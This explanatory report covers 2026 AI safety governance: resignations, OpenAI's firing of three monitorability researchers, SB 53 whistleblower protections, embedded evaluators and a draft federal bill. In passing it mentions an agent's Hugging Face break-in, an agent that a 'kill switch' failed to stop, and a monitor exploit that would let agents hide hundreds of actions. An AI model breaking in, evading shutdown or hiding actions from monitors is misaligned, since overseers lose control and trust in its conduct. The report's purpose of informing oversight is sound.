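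Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, days after the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. He warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that his warning went viral. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested.

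On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its work. He also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Mowshowitz credits Coxon with finally prompting more people in the industry to say what they already believed. The timing fits, but the report on the break-in had appeared only about two weeks earlier, and Amodei may already have been working on his essay. Coxon's resignation probably made the companies act sooner, but it is much less clear that they would have done nothing without it.

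David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI fixed safety problems only after they emerged, citing the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI companies to hire safety specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had such a colleague at OpenAI.

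Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team until that February, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He thought practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the company's practice of releasing models and learning from their use "a massive success". He argued that if people had now learned that further scaling was too dangerous, they had learned it through those releases. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, answered that companies had also used this reasoning to justify shipping products with flaws they already knew about. None of these statements was OpenAI's official response.

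According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that its pace made this nearly impossible. OpenAI was rewriting its framework when it lost someone who knew in detail how the framework was supposed to work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had been trying to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's investigators had used this written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. The three researchers feared that models with new designs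 would do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

Over the summer, Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in.

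On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, managers called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

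The researchers and the company give different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and leaked nothing |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She opened one by mistake, reported it, and had earlier asked OpenAI to remove her access |

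OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described. In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

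Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a leak investigation could also lead a company to dismiss several people at once, and OpenAI has published too little evidence for outsiders to judge. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, keeping them secret leaves other staff unsure what they may say to an evaluator.

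Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies on 8 October, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve monitorability. OpenAI agreed that the whole industry, itself included, needed to commit to monitorability. It announced its outside evaluators five weeks later, but it had already been negotiating their contracts, so the letter may not have changed much.

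### What California law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees a legal right to report catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage through, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A protected employee can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and inform directors and officers about reports at least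 quarterly.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps employees considerably, because the employer usually holds most of the records.

SB 53's whistleblower protection still has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a capability researcher who discovers a danger may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, posts a warning online or gives confidential details to an outside evaluator. The Right to Warn letter had called for protecting some public disclosures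 of this kind.

In the OpenAI dismissals, protection under SB 53 depends heavily on who received the information. Korbak's warnings to managers could count as protected reports if he reasonably believed that losing monitorability created a specific and substantial danger. The same rule would not protect messages to Greenblatt, even if they described the same danger. If OpenAI proved that it would have dismissed Korbak over those messages alone, he would lose any SB 53 claim.

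SB 53 also gives company rules some legal force. A large developer must publish its safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time the developer violates it. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore does more to expose secret breaches than to prevent deliberate changes, and the attorney general can act on a breach only after learning of it.

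### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation. In principle, the evaluator has both an employee's knowledge and an outsider's freedom to report bad news, though how much of each depends on the contract.

Anthropic has given METR the broadest access so far. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

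OpenAI first tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

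On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will evaluate OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

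| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Access announced on 15 October |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Code, documents and some technical staff for three weeks | A broad summary; no right to disclose redactions | Finished in August, published in October |
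| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Redactions of confidential material; staff conversations need confirmation | A team of six for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Six weeks from early December |

METR says it has also published reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The two organisations had already worked together on such reviews for a year, so these don't show what the new access adds.

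Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

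OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI also has a fair reason for caution, because evaluators who see valuable designs could later work for a rival. But the secrecy withholds some of the most important evidence. If a company adopted an architecture that hides more of a model's reasoning, an evaluator with no access to the architecture would have to infer the change from the model's behavior.

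The approved list also limits what an evaluator can learn about the company's conduct. An employee who thinks managers skipped a required review is unlikely to ask those managers for permission to mention it. If an Apollo evaluator hears about it anyway, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement.

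OpenAI's four projects test models and technical safeguards. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could find that a monitor works well without learning whether executives launched a model before the Safety Advisory Group had seen the evidence. To check whether the company follows its rules, someone would need access to records of its decisions as well as its models.

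Payment can also affect independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Goodfire is less independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

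Even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited back. Both companies choose their evaluators, and Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that embarrasses the company may lose the access it needs to do its work. Longer contracts that companies could cancel only for a stated cause would reduce this pressure.

The published terms give no evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. But Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release and has no known technical staff of its own, so reporting to it directly may be more useful than the public report.

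### Audits required by law or by pledge

An evaluator who depends on an invitation can lose access when a pilot ends. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, so a company can't respond to a critical report by declining another audit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its embedded evaluations as a way to comply with the law.

The effect of a compulsory audit depends on who reads the findings and how soon, since the audit does not by itself give the auditor power over a launch. An annual audit could show that a company repeatedly released models before it had finished testing them. It would come too late to prevent those releases, but a company that expected the audit would have a reason to follow its rules.

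OpenAI instead linked its evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

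A board safety committee would add little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had such committees, but it could matter more at companies without one. The committee can see confidential records and question executives, but it has only the powers that the company gives it.

The external auditor has the same weakness as an embedded evaluator, because the companies choose who does the work. OpenAI said in November that its assessments "support" its Accord commitments, and Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access. These are the main visible steps so far. The companies have started to admit outsiders, but a signatory could still hire a friendly auditor for a narrow task and claim to have complied.

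### Federal proposals to replace state rules

State laws are the main source of mandatory outside checks, but Congress could override them. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, after Politico published its contents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

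The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks and to accept regular assessments by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators could still have a reason to please a client if they hoped for further work. An evaluator who expected a client to keep paying $2 million a year for five more years could lose $10 million by offending it.

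Evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. To halt the model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days and that the government would have to show that no milder measure would work. He doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent under the draft's wording.

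In exchange, the draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, including the Illinois audits and much of SB 53. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that states would keep their whistleblower laws. But part of SB 53's whistleblower protection is for employees who report violations of its own disclosure rules, and they would have less to report if those rules were overridden.

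Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but said it gave the government weaker powers than the FRONTIER Act to make rules and order an emergency shutdown. He preferred the Anthropic draft's provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information, as Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

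Anthropic has some reason to fear broad federal powers. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An official with wide discretion could use a safety law to punish a company for political reasons. Wiblin accepts this worry but thinks it supports leaving power with the states, or at least letting state attorneys general ask the same court for an order.

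Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Anthropic had not offered to leave states the power to order a shutdown, which is much stronger than the power to require that a company be capable of one.
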